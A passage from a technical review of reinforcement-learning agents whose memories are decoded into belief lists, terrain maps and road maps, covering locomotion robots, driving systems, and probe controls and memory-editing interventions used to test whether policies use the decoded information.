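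*Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) trains two language models with different rewards. One maintains a list of claims about a text-based game world, each with a label ranging from "confirmed" to "unknown". The other chooses actions from this list, the goal and the latest observation. The first model is rewarded partly for claims that match the true state, and the second only for completing the task, so no action is rewarded just for making the list more accurate. With the smaller of two base models, average success was 72.8 percent, compared with 58.3 percent for an agent trained on task reward alone. With the larger one, it was 79.3 percent compared with 74.0 percent, though the agent trained on task reward alone did better in cooking games, with 75.5 percent against 69.0 percent.

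The claims became better calibrated over an episode, as they should when evidence accumulates. However, Singh and colleagues also rewarded the first model for using a wide variety of labels. This reward would penalize an agent that has seen everything and correctly labels every claim "confirmed". In *Rewarding Beliefs, Not Actions* (2026), language agents also write out a belief before they reason and act, but the extra signal depends on whether their beliefs are consistent with their later behavior.

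Scoring a stated belief against the truth can also encourage guessing. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent looking for a red cylinder under one of four cups. The agent has lifted two cups, so the cylinder must be under cup 2 or cup 4. A judge that knows the answer and scores the share of true claims gives "cup 2 or 4" one half. It gives "cup 4" 1 if that is right and 0 if it is wrong, which also averages one half if the two cups are equally likely. If cup 4 had a 70 percent chance, the guess would average 0.7 and score higher than the honest answer.

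Both the scoring rule and the use of the true state contribute to the problem. With cross-entropy, as in a map loss, the agent would score best on average by reporting the probability it actually believes, but each individual score would still depend on luck. Sin and colleagues removed the luck by computing the exact belief in the simulator and using it to reward actions. In their main version, the reward compares each action with what a planner would do given the same evidence, rather than scoring the agent's stated belief. Answering "cup 4" while two cups remain possible therefore gets the same low score whether or not the answer is right.

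The researchers trained three models that take images and text, and tested each on three sets of tasks. Accuracy improved in all nine cases, by 17.1 percent on average, while training on the final outcome alone made the models worse on average. When the models had insufficient evidence and stated that several answers were possible, they still picked one on 3 to 68 percent of turns before training and on 0.1 to 2.2 percent after.

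The agents' stated beliefs did not become consistently more exact, and with the same amount of evidence their answers were no more accurate than before. The gain came from gathering more evidence before answering. A map loss instead improves what the agent keeps from its observations, and the agent still has to learn from reward when it has seen enough. Sin and colleagues gave their agents the full history at every turn, so these agents had little need for a better memory. An agent that has to carry everything in a hidden state might need both kinds of training.

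## Decoding terrain and road maps from robots and vehicles

A walking robot without a camera has to store the terrain in its memory, because it can detect how high a step is only by bumping into it. The decoded map is a set of heights at points around the robot, and a simulator provides the exact value of each height.

Three papers use decoded maps in different ways. Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, fitted a decoder to an already trained controller only to inspect its hidden state. Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, trained a controller to copy an expert and reconstruct the true terrain at the same time. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SleepWalking*, trained a controller on reward and reconstruction together, then removed the decoder.

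### A decoder fitted only to look

Lee and colleagues worked with ANYmal, a four-legged robot that in their experiments sensed only its own joints and body motion. They first used reward to train a teacher that received information the robot could not sense, such as friction and the height of the terrain at nine points around each foot. A student without this information then learned to imitate the teacher. A student network trained directly on reward did not even learn to keep its balance.

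The student has no recurrent memory. It reads a window of the last two seconds of measurements and condenses it into 64 numbers, $l_t$. Its loss has two terms,

$$L = (\bar a_t - a_t)^2 + (\bar l_t - l_t)^2,$$

where $a_t$ is the action and the bars mark the teacher's values. The teacher computes $\bar l_t$ from the privileged information alone, so the second term trains the student to store a compressed description of the terrain and the robot's contact with it. Without that term, the student did about as well on slopes and when pushed, but it failed more often at steps.

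Lee and colleagues fitted the decoder after training the student, with the student's weights frozen. But the student had already learned from privileged information, so a clear map is not evidence that training on reward alone would have produced one.

For each quantity $y$ other than foot contact, the decoder outputs a mean $m$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and its loss is $(m-y)^2/2\sigma^2 + \log\sigma$. A larger $\sigma$ shrinks the first term but raises the second, so the decoder learns to output a $\sigma$ about as large as its typical error. The map therefore shows how uncertain each height is.

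In one test, the robot walked into a step 16.8 centimeters high. On flat ground it lifted its front left foot no higher than 12.9 centimeters, so the foot hit the step. The decoded ground height in front of the forelegs then rose and became more uncertain, and the robot lifted its foot as high as 22.5 centimeters to get over. On a wet whiteboard, the decoded friction fell as soon as the first foot slipped, and recovered about two seconds after the robot returned to normal ground. The student's window is also two seconds long, so the estimate may have recovered because the slip was no longer in the window.

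Lee and colleagues call these reconstructions a "strong indicator" that the policy builds an internal representation of the environment and uses it to make decisions. The evidence for the representation is good, although the decoder also received the robot's current measurements and may have relied partly on those. The evidence that the policy uses the representation is weaker. Lee and colleagues measured how strongly the commanded foot height responded to small changes in each past measurement, and the response to measurements from the moment of the collision stayed high while the robot stepped up. The action therefore depended on the collision, but the network could have learned to lift a foot higher after something stops it, without estimating any heights.

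### A gate between the sensors and the memory

Miki and colleagues gave ANYmal depth cameras or lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Software combines the readings into an elevation map, and the controller receives 52 heights around each foot from this map. These heights are often wrong, so the controller has to learn when to rely on them. For example, tall grass looks like solid ground to the sensors, and a reflective floor can look like a trench.

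It does this with a gate. A recurrent network takes the body measurements $o_t^p$, the features $l_t^e$ computed from the sensed heights, and its own hidden state $h_t$:

$$(b'_t,\, h_{t+1}) = \mathrm{RNN}(h_t, o_t^p, l_t^e), \qquad \alpha = \sigma(g_a(b'_t)), \qquad b_t = \alpha \odot l_t^e + g_b(b'_t).$$

The function $\sigma$ keeps each number in $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and $g_a$ and $g_b$ are small networks. Each of the 96 height features is multiplied by its own number in $\alpha$. Where that number is near 1, the feature passes straight into the vector $b_t$, which Miki and colleagues call the belief state (a learned summary, not a list of probabilities). Where it is near 0, the gate blocks the feature and $b_t$ depends on the recurrent network's output. The policy takes $b_t$ and the body measurements as input. A decoder with the same kind of gate reconstructs the true heights and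 privileged quantities such as friction.

The student's loss is the imitation error plus 0.5 times the reconstruction error. Only the teacher was trained with reward. Miki and colleagues corrupted the heights during training so that the gate would learn when to close. In 60 percent of cases the noise was ordinary, in 30 percent the heights around a foot could be far off, and in 10 percent the noise was so large that the heights were useless.

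The gate improved the reconstruction mainly when sensor noise was small. On terrain made of scattered boxes, it cut the squared error from 0.0034 to 0.0021 with small noise but only from 0.0031 to 0.0030 with large noise. Miki and colleagues also tested a version without recurrence, which failed to reconstruct the privileged information. They did not test a version without the reconstruction loss, so their results don't show how much that loss helped the robot walk.

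When the sensors work well, the decoded terrain may be little more than a copy of the current reading, so obstacles that produce misleading readings are a better test of what the memory adds. Miki and colleagues placed a foam block in the robot's path. The block looked solid but could not support a foot. At first the decoded terrain matched the sensor readings. Once the foot sank in, the decoded height dropped, and it stayed low after the foot had left the ground. The sensors still showed a block at that point, so the correction must have come from the memory.

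A block of clear acrylic produced the opposite error. The sensors didn't detect it, so the robot walked as if on flat ground until it hit the block. The decoded terrain then rose and the robot changed its gait. When its sensors were covered, the robot bumped into the first stair, the decoded terrain changed in the same way, and the robot climbed the stairs. It landed hard on the way down but kept its balance.

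In these tests, the decoded terrain and the gait changed after the same contact. This would happen if the policy acted on the revised terrain estimate, but a collision can also change the gait of a robot that has no internal estimate of the terrain's shape. Pictures of the tests show the sensed heights, which the controller receives, as red dots and the decoded heights, which it does not receive, as blue dots.

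The decoder gives a single height for each point, with no measure of uncertainty. This matters near a cliff, where the edge hides the ground beyond. Miki and colleagues report that the policy then acts as if the surface continues, so the robot may step off and fall. They suggest estimating uncertainty explicitly, so that a robot could probe uncertain ground with its foot.

In *Learning Perceptive Bipedal Locomotion over Irregular Terrain* (2023), van Marum, Sabatelli and Kasaei applied the same encoder and decoder to a simulated two-legged robot, Cassie. They trained the student on a million steps recorded from the teacher, whereas Miki and colleagues let the student walk and had the teacher supply the correct actions. A teacher with perfect terrain information rarely trips, so its recordings probably contain few collisions, and a robot most needs to revise its map after a collision.

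### Learning from reward and terrain together

Pan and colleagues trained their controller, SWAQ, in one stage without a teacher. It has no terrain sensors. Every 20 milliseconds, the humanoid version receives 50 numbers describing its joints, body motion, previous action, gait timing and commanded speed. A recurrent network followed by one more layer turns the history of these inputs into a vector $h_t$ of 256 numbers. A policy head with two hidden layers and an output layer converts $h_t$ into target joint positions.

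During training, a decoder also reads $h_t$ and predicts three things about the next step: the body's velocity, the 50 inputs without sensor noise, and the terrain height at 54 points. With $y_{t+1}$ for the true values and $\hat y_{t+1}$ for the decoded ones, the losses are

$$L_{\text{rec}} = \lVert W(y_{t+1} - \hat y_{t+1})\rVert^2, \qquad L = L_{\text{PPO}} + \lambda L_{\text{rec}}.$$

$W$ rescales the quantities to make them comparable, and $L_{\text{PPO}}$ is the loss of a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Training on the reconstruction error updates the recurrent network but not the policy head, which learns only from reward.

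Pan and colleagues chose the next time step as the target so that the memory would have to hold information that helps predict what happens next, as well as describe the present. This can matter for joint speeds and contacts, but it makes little difference for the terrain, because a robot walking at one meter per second moves only two centimeters in a 20-millisecond time step. The terrain target mainly trains the robot to remember what its feet have touched.

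The training terrain became harder as the robots improved, so the level they reached measures how well they walk. The table compares SWAQ with four other controllers trained with the same reward. The speed error is the average over the last 100 rounds of training.

| Controller | Terrain information | Peak average terrain level | Forward speed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network without memory | None | 4.15 | 0.587 |
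| Transformer | None | 4.49 | 0.581 |
| DreamWaQ | None | 4.82 | 0.485 |
| SWAQ | None | 5.54 | 0.567 |
| Recurrent network | Height map as input | 5.89 | 0.557 |

SWAQ reached a level 15 percent higher than DreamWaQ, the best competing controller without terrain sensing, and closed about two thirds of the gap between DreamWaQ and the controller that receives a height map. But its speed error was 17 percent larger than DreamWaQ's. DreamWaQ estimates the robot's velocity and feeds the estimate to its policy, which may help it hold the commanded speed. SWAQ was also walking on harder terrain by the end of training, so the two speed errors were measured under different conditions.

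Some of SWAQ's lead may come from its longer memory, so the comparison with DreamWaQ doesn't by itself show that a decoder on the side works better than an estimate fed to the policy. DreamWaQ's input covers only the last ten observations, or 0.2 seconds, and the transformer's covers 16. Both windows are too short to include a stair that the robot touched half a second ago, while SWAQ's recurrent memory has no fixed limit.

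The ablation is a fairer test of the reconstruction loss. Pan and colleagues retrained the same recurrent network without the terrain target, without the robot-state targets, and without either, which left an agent trained only on reward. The reward-only agent did clearly worst in return, terrain level and speed tracking, while removing just one kind of target hurt performance less. They explain that the targets overlap, because the angles of a robot's legs on a staircase already carry some information about the stairs. The terrain map therefore contributed to the improvement, but targets that contain no map could provide part of the same benefit.

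They also prove that if the decoder's reconstruction error is $\varepsilon$, then under certain smoothness and coverage conditions, the best policy that reads the memory earns at most on the order of $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ less than the best policy that reads the true values. This result applies to the best possible policy, so a trained one may still ignore the information.

After training, Pan and colleagues deleted the decoder, which removed about 93,000 of the 575,000 weights. The remaining network took a humanoid up and down a real six-step staircase, and a version trained for a four-legged robot managed one with three steps. Both robots struck the first stair, lifted the leg higher and then settled into a climbing gait. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) uses a similar decoder in a robot with a depth camera. Pan and colleagues write that this decoder reconstructs terrain heights from the recurrent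 memory and is absent from the finished controller, but that training takes several stages and starts from teachers with privileged information.

### What the first stair does to the map

A simulation recording shows how SWAQ's decoded terrain changes when the humanoid meets a staircase. Just before contact, the robot cannot detect the stairs. When its left foot strikes the first stair, the decoded ground slopes upward by 0.175 radians (10 degrees), while the true slope is about 0.3 radians (17 degrees). The right foot then makes further, lighter contacts. After 0.42 seconds the decoded slope has overshot to more than 0.5 radians (29 degrees), and by 0.52 seconds the map shows a recognizable ascent. The slope moves toward the true value once the left foot stands firmly on the first stair, one second after the collision.

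The overshoot does not necessarily mean the memory is faulty. The training stairs could be as steep as 25 centimeters of height on 28 centimeters of depth, or about 42 degrees, so a much steeper staircase than the real one may have been consistent with the first few bumps. But this is one recording, and only a comparison over many staircases could show whether the estimate is too steep on average.

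Even during steady climbing, the decoded map smooths the stair edges into something close to a ramp. Pan and colleagues attribute this to the averaging effect of squared error.

In another test, the controller ran for one second on predicted inputs instead of real measurements. The decoder predicted the next inputs, the controller acted on them, and this repeated 50 times. The predicted robot kept climbing with alternating legs if the test started during steady climbing, but quickly lost its balance if the test started just after the first collision. This does not mean that the real robot would have fallen. The controller never received the decoded terrain, so the test doesn't show what it would do with a different map.

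### The terrain estimate just before the action

Pan and colleagues tested how far terrain information persists through the layers leading to the action. They froze the trained controller and fitted linear probes to the shared vector $h_t$ and the two hidden layers of the policy head that follow it. They scored each probe in new environments by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a probe that does no better than predicting the average. The probes had two targets, the true terrain and the terrain decoded by SWAQ. The table gives the results for the last layer before the action.

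| Target | True value | Decoded value |
|---|---|---|
| All 54 heights | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Forward slope | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| Body velocity | 0.76 | 0.88 |

The last layer therefore matches the robot's estimate more closely than it matches reality. Although the reconstruction loss never trained this layer directly, the layer still contains the estimate in a form the output layer could easily use. This suggests that the policy acts on the estimate.

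The gap between 0.54 and 0.92 is weaker evidence than it looks. The decoded terrain is computed from $h_t$, and so is every layer of the policy head. The true terrain also contains things that the robot has had no chance to learn. Suppose the decoder outputs the average true height given $h_t$. Its remaining error is then unpredictable from $h_t$ or from any later layer, and the two scores are tied together:

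$$R^2_{\text{true}} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat y)}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}\; R^2_{\text{decoded}}.$$

The ratio is the share of the terrain's variation that the decoder captures. For the 54 heights, it would have to be $0.54/0.92$, or 59 percent. A decoder that captured this share would produce the same gap even if the policy ignored the terrain.

The high score of 0.92 doesn't prove that the policy uses the terrain estimate either. The number of inputs implies that the humanoid has 13 driven joints, so the output layer reduces 128 numbers to 13. At least 115 independent directions in the last hidden layer therefore don't affect the action, and the terrain estimate could lie mostly in those. Terrain information could reach that layer without being useful, since even a layer with random weights passes on much of its input. Fitting the same probes to a policy head with random weights would show how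 much of the 0.92 is possible without training the head.

The policy may also rely on something that is only correlated with the terrain, such as the robot's posture. A robot on a staircase holds its legs differently from one on flat ground, so a probe can partly infer the stairs from posture. If the policy responds only to posture, the probe will still find terrain in its layers. An intervention that changes the terrain estimate but leaves the posture information alone could show whether the policy uses the terrain estimate itself.

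### Road maps from driving agents

Driving researchers have used decoded maps mainly to make learned driving policies easier to understand. Chen, Li and Tomizuka (2020), in *Interpretable End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy to drive a simulated car in city traffic. A model trained alongside the policy compresses the car's sensor data into a latent state, a vector that serves as the hidden state. A decoder turns this vector into a bird's-eye image of the road and the surrounding vehicles. The policy uses the latent state and does not receive the image.

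The decoded images differed from the true ones by 0.032 per pixel on average. An average over pixels hides the errors that matter most in traffic. In a 64 by 64 pixel image, leaving out a car that covers 40 pixels adds at most 0.01 to that average. An error rate for vehicles near the planned route would be more informative.

Chen and colleagues used the images to examine two collisions. If the other car is missing from the image, the latent state may not have encoded it, and if the car is there, the policy may have responded badly. Both conclusions are uncertain because the decoder and the policy may use different parts of the latent state. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the image does not explain the policy's decisions.

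*ME³-BEV* (2025) adds a similar decoder to a newer reinforcement learning driver. The decoder passes the latent features through a convolutional layer and a ResNet, a deep image network pretrained on other data, then enlarges the result into a labeled map of the road. According to the paper, this helps verify that the features agree with the usual aims of perception and makes the system more transparent. The maps can support the first claim, but a network as powerful as a ResNet may also fill in roads from what it learned about typical scenes, as the decoder of Wijmans and colleagues did with corridor walls. A good map also would not show which features the driving policy relies on.

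*Trajectory Evaluation via Rollout-Free World Model for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) presents RFWorld, a system in which the map exists only during training. RFWorld scores 1,024 possible paths for the car and picks the best. Earlier systems of this kind predicted a separate future scene for every path, which is slow and lets errors build up from one predicted step to the next. RFWorld instead builds one memory from recent lidar data and the current camera images and uses it to score all the paths.

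This memory is a grid of feature vectors laid out like the road seen from above. During training, a small network reweights the features according to how far into the future the map should be, and a decoder then draws the road map for that moment. The errors in the present and future maps train the memory. RFWorld decodes no maps while driving. For each point on a possible path, it reads the memory at a few nearby places, and a network combines these features with the car's own motion to predict how safe the path is and how closely it resembles human driving.

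The grid ties the map to the decision more closely than in the earlier driving systems. The decoder draws each part of the map largely from the features stored for that part of the road, and the scoring network uses many of the same features to score a path that crosses it. A parked truck missing from the decoded map is therefore some reason to worry about paths through that spot. But the scoring network can also use features that the decoder doesn't, so the missing truck may still lower a path's score.

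RFWorld scored 90.5 on NAVSIM, a test built from real driving data. This was the highest score among the learned systems that Wang and colleagues compared using the same image network. The score depends on the whole system, including how it proposes paths and its training on simulator feedback, so it doesn't measure how much the map loss contributed.

*Distill to Think, Foresee to Act* (2026) gives the map a larger role. Its model predicts the road map four seconds ahead, and the paper says reinforcement learning tries out and scores possible paths within these predictions. A mistake in the map can then affect which paths the policy learns to choose. The paper acknowledges that the outlines of very small objects may be slightly imprecise but claims that this never harms the overall structure of the scene. Its evidence is a set of example images, which can't rule out rare errors, and even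 a small error could matter if the object is a pedestrian.

### Side output or input to control

In the controllers of Lee, Miki, Pan, Chen and their colleagues, and in RFWorld, the decoded map is a side output, so editing it would not change how the robot or vehicle moves. A designer could instead make the map the controller's only source of terrain information, much as Gupta and colleagues did with explicit beliefs. A person looking at the map would then know what terrain information the robot is acting on.

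A controller that reads only the decoded map loses everything the map leaves out. If SWAQ's policy could read only the decoded terrain, it would have to treat a staircase as a ramp. With the map as a side output, the policy can still use any information in its memory about where the edge is. Pan and colleagues also point out that errors in an explicit estimate pass directly to the policy that depends on it.

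DreamWaQ lies between the two, since its policy receives an estimated velocity and a learned terrain code along with the current measurements. A person can check the velocity, but the terrain code is as unreadable as any other hidden vector. Whether a person can read an estimate is separate from whether the policy uses it. Pan and colleagues argue for leaving the policy free to organize its own memory, but they accept that an explicit estimate may be better where people need calibrated outputs, interpretability or independent verification.

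## Testing whether the map shows what the agent knows and uses

A decoded map can look convincing without showing what the agent knows and uses. This can happen because most of the world is empty, because the decoder has learned what worlds usually look like, or because the memory holds facts that the policy never uses. Each of these explanations needs a separate test.

### Scoring the map

On the 12 by 12 grid, a blank prey map gets 143 of 144 cells right, so a raw score needs two others beside it. One is the loss of the best constant map, $L_{\text{const}}$, which uses nothing from the agent's memory. The other is the loss of the best map that anyone could compute from the agent's observations, $L_{\text{best}}$. The decoder's share of the possible improvement is then

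$$\text{skill} = \frac{L_{\text{const}} - L_{\text{decoded}}}{L_{\text{const}} - L_{\text{best}}}.$$

Allchin scores accuracy in this way, with a best possible value of 1 because the history in those tasks fully determines the state.

Suppose a lone agent has searched 60 of 144 cells and found nothing. The best map gives each of the other 84 cells a probability of 1/84. Its expected squared error, summed over the grid, is 0.988, compared with 0.993 for a constant map that gives every cell 1/144. The errors differ by only about 0.5 percent, even though the agent has ruled out more than 40 percent of the grid. The difference is clearer in cross-entropy, which is 6.39 bits for the best map and 7.17 for the constant one. A decoded map with a loss of 6.6 bits would have a skill of 0.73.

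Each channel needs a separate score, or good scores on easy channels will hide poor scores on hard ones. Within a channel, common answers can hide rare ones in the same way. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, decoded the plans of an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. For every square, a probe predicted which direction the agent would next enter it from, if ever. The answer for most squares is "never", so a probe that always gave this answer would have high accuracy. Instead of accuracy, they used macro F1, which scores each possible answer separately and then averages the scores, so rare answers count as much as common ones.

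A calibration check catches maps that are too confident. Researchers collect all the cells with a decoded value of about 0.3, for example, and check whether about 30 percent of them contain the prey. They should do this separately for different stages of the game, because errors at different stages can cancel out. Suppose a decoder gives 0.5 to a cell next to the agent both at the start, when the prey is there 1 percent of the time, and at the end, when it is there 99 percent of the time. If the check includes equal numbers of cells from the start and the end, half of them contain the prey, and the map looks perfectly calibrated. In the maps that Luo and colleagues published, every agent's first grid puts the prey nearby, so these maps might pass a check over whole games but fail one for the first step.

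### How much the decoder supplies

A map's good score may still be due in large part to the decoder. To check this, researchers can fit the same decoder to an untrained memory and to the current observation alone, as Pasukonis and colleagues did. They can also fit it to shuffled labels, which pair each memory with the wrong map. As Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers*, a decoder can extract significant information even from random features, so an untrained network is a more demanding comparison than chance.

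*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) applied these controls to IRIS and DIAMOND. Both are world models, networks that learn to predict what a player will see next in a game. The table gives $R^2$ for linear decoders on the game Breakout.

| What the decoder was fitted to | Ball, horizontal position | Paddle position |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | −1.21 | −1.14 |
| Shuffled labels | −0.51 | −0.53 |
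| Raw pixels | −1.31 | 0.999 |
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.999 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 1.000 |

A linear decoder can read the paddle's position straight from the pixels, so finding that position inside the models is weak evidence of what they learned. Finding the ball's position is better evidence. The strongly negative scores mean that the decoder overfitted, so a fairer baseline than −1.2 is 0, the score for always predicting the average. In IRIS, the part that compresses each image already had an $R^2$ of 0.83 for the ball, and the much larger network that makes the predictions added only 0.02.

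Simpler decoders are a further check, but they can miss information that is present. In one of DIAMOND's later layers, a linear decoder scored −0.27 for the ball and a small nonlinear network scored 0.91, though the network may also have computed more of the answer itself rather than reading it from the layer.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a decoder can do by itself. They trained decoders called probes to predict each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the internal vectors of a language model called ELMo. Their control task assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Because these labels are unrelated to grammar, a probe can succeed only by recognizing the word and memorizing its label. They defined selectivity as the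 probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 on the control, and the difference, 26.0, is its selectivity. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of 4.5, so the extra layer added almost nothing except a greater ability to memorize. Shrinking that layer from 1,000 units to 10 kept the accuracy at 97.2 and raised the selectivity to 16.6. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between two layers of a network. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0).

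Later work found a weakness in this measure. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe scored 74.48 percent on the control task. That score would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but other tests pointed the opposite way. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that random labels rule out any help from the representation. A representation that makes each word easy to recognize also makes the control task easier. An alternative method keeps the real labels and scrambles the representation. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) found that the two methods largely agree on which probes to prefer in English, French and Spanish. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation encodes a property, but it is safer to use selectivity to choose between decoders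 of the same memory.

For maps, the control should test for the most likely shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted which internal states of a language model would succeed in a transplant experiment. States from early in the model's reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting how early a state came. One control shuffled the real labels only among states from the same position. All 50 probes in the main results still did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

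In the search game, the decoder's likely shortcut is to guess the prey's location from the agent's own position. To test for this, researchers could shuffle the true prey maps among moments when an agent stood in the same cell at the same stage of the game, then refit the decoder. The refitted decoder could still learn that the prey tends to be close to an agent that has stopped moving, but not where the prey was in a particular game. The difference in accuracy between the original decoder and this one would measure how much the agent's memory holds about the prey itself.

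### Changing the memory and watching the agent

None of these controls shows that the policy uses the information. For that, researchers have to intervene. Suppose an agent in the search game is in the middle of the grid, its decoded map shows the prey four cells to the east, and it moves east with probability 0.8. Let $G'$ be the same decoded map with the prey moved four cells to the west and everything else unchanged. The researchers look for a small change $\delta$ to the hidden state that produces this map:

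$$\min_\delta\; \lVert D(h+\delta) - G'\rVert^2 + \mu\lVert\delta\rVert^2.$$

The second term, with weight $\mu$, keeps the change small. The policy then acts on $h+\delta$. If the agent now heads west, and random changes of the same size do not have this effect, the policy is using information that the decoder also reads. If the agent moves erratically, the change has probably damaged the memory.

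The map may also change while the agent keeps going east. In the network of Luo and colleagues, a single layer turns the 64 numbers in the hidden state into scores for five moves and for sending a message. The move probabilities depend only on the four independent differences between the five move scores, and the probability of sending a message depends on one more quantity. At least 59 independent directions in the hidden state therefore have no effect on the current action. If $\delta$ lies in those directions, the map can change completely without changing any action probability.

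Before concluding that the policy ignores the map, the researchers should follow the agent for several steps, because the hidden state also affects the next hidden state and the outgoing messages. The network's second memory vector may still hold the old location and restore it one step later, and a teammate's message could also restore it. So the researchers need to block messages about the prey and either change both vectors or repeat the change to the hidden state at every step.

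A search for $\delta$ can also find a change that makes the decoder show a prey in the west without resembling any memory the agent would form of one. To get a more natural edit, the researchers could run pairs of games that differ only in where the agent saw the prey, and use the average difference between the resulting hidden states.

Allchin ran a simpler version of this test on recurrent agents that steer a sequence of symbols. Allchin edited the hidden state by moving it along the direction that the decoder associated with another task state, then checked whether the agent's preferred action changed to the right one for that state. In seven policies trained with an extra loss on the true state, the action changed this way in 32 to 68 percent of cases, compared with 0 to 21 percent for random edits of the same size. This is fairly direct evidence that agents can use what such a loss puts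 into their memory, though the tasks are tiny.

Results were more mixed for policies trained on reward alone. In a task where the sequence had to end in 101, the edits changed the action as predicted in 4 to 47 percent of cases, depending on the training run. In two of the five runs, they did no better than random edits. A decoder could read the state well in this task, but that did not predict whether the policy used what the decoder read.

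Bush and colleagues changed an agent's behaviour over whole episodes by editing its memory. The agent learned Sokoban from reward alone, and its memory is laid out like the 8 by 8 board, with 32 numbers per square in each of three layers. A linear probe learned one vector for each possible plan for a square, such as "enter from the left" or "never". To change the plan for a square, they added the matching vector to that square's memory. The agent sees the whole board, so the probe's maps show what it will do, not what it believes about hidden objects.

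They built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally chose the short route. The edits marked the short route as "never" and pointed the first step toward the long one. The table gives the percentage of levels that the agent solved by the long route after these edits.

| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
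|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The plan decoded after an edit also switched to the long route, which suggests that the agent behaved differently because its plan had changed. Random vectors succeeded in roughly 30 percent of levels in five of the six comparisons, with standard deviations of up to 38 points across five sets of vectors. An experiment with a single random vector could easily have made the probe's vectors look much better or worse than they are.

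Zhang's interventions on world models lack this control. Zhang shifted the hidden states in the fifth layer of IRIS along the direction found by each probe and measured how much the predictions changed. The correlation between the size of the shift and the size of the change was 0.97 for both coordinates of the ball and for the paddle. Zhang takes this as confirmation that the model uses these representations, but larger shifts in almost any direction would probably change the predictions more. The measurement also doesn't show whether the predicted ball moved to the intended place. Zhang measured changes in predictions, not in an agent's actions, and gives no intervention results for DIAMOND.

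Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, set a stricter standard. Their recurrent model predicts the motion of two colliding objects with a hidden state of 192 numbers. They edited this state using differences between hidden states in paired runs, one of which had a changed velocity. After a single edit, the model predicted the next 12 steps by itself, and they compared these predictions with a simulation that had the new velocity. They also compared the edit with no edit, random edits and edits meant for a different target. Velocity edits passed these tests using only four directions in the hidden state, but position edits failed the specificity tests, so the method may not work for moving a prey on a map.

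### A map that the policy ignores

Joint training puts a readable map into the memory, but the combined loss doesn't require the policy to use it. For example, a network could split its 64 numbers into two halves. One half holds a rough heading toward the prey, and the action layer reads only that half. The other half holds the full map, and only the decoder reads it. The reward loss and the map loss could both be low, even though editing the second half would change the decoded map without changing the agent's moves.

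Training on reward still pushes the policy somewhat toward using the map. It increases the action layer's weights on the map half if those numbers help to predict which moves turn out better than the critic's estimate. The split can therefore last if the heading already contains everything the policy needs in training, or if training stops too soon. It would matter most in unfamiliar situations where the two halves disagree, because the agent could then walk the wrong way even though its map was right.

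Nobody has tested Luo and colleagues' agents for such a split, and the layer-by-layer decoding of Pan and colleagues' walking robot doesn't rule one out.

Probes can also read information from other networks that those networks may not use. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, studied a recurrent network that solves mazes and Sudoku puzzles by repeatedly revising two internal states. Linear probes could tell with about 90 percent accuracy whether, for example, the network's current path connected the start to the goal. Removing the directions that the probes used had no more effect on the answers than removing random ones. The states themselves were still essential, since replacing one with the state from a different maze reduced the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points from the fourth step on. The network may compute its path from other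 directions, or it may store the same fact in several places, so that removing one copy changes little. An edit with no effect is therefore weaker evidence about what the network uses than one with the predicted effect.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found both kinds of information behind a single probe, which reads whether a language model treats a statement as true. They split the model's internal activity into thousands of components and removed small groups of them. Removing components that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer flipped up to 27 percent of answers. Removing an equal number that mattered mainly to the probe flipped 6 percent, and removing random ones flipped 1 percent. In one comparison, the components that mattered mainly to the probe shifted its reading about five times as much as the shared ones.

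### Making the policy act through the readable layer

A concept bottleneck is meant to ensure that the agent uses the map. The network first predicts named facts, called concepts, and then chooses its action from those predictions. Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023) trained teams of agents this way in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. When an expert corrected wrong concepts during play, the agents performed better.

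Interventions confirm that such policies depend on their readable layer. *Escaping Local Views* (2026) trained agents that won a StarCraft battle in all ten test games. Switching off either of two concepts cut the win rate to zero, and switching off either of two others cut it to 10 percent. The agents had learned these concepts without labels, and the researchers named the concepts afterwards. The losses prove that the policy depends on those inputs but not that the names are right, because damage to any essential input could have the same effect.

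*Prism* (2026) reports a bottleneck for the board game Go that did not measurably hurt play. One concept was active in 15.4 percent of positions. The test suppressed it by replacing the agent's moves in those positions with random legal ones, which lowered the win rate against a standard program from 100 to 51.8 percent. This measures how much good moves matter in those positions, not whether the concept means what its description suggests.

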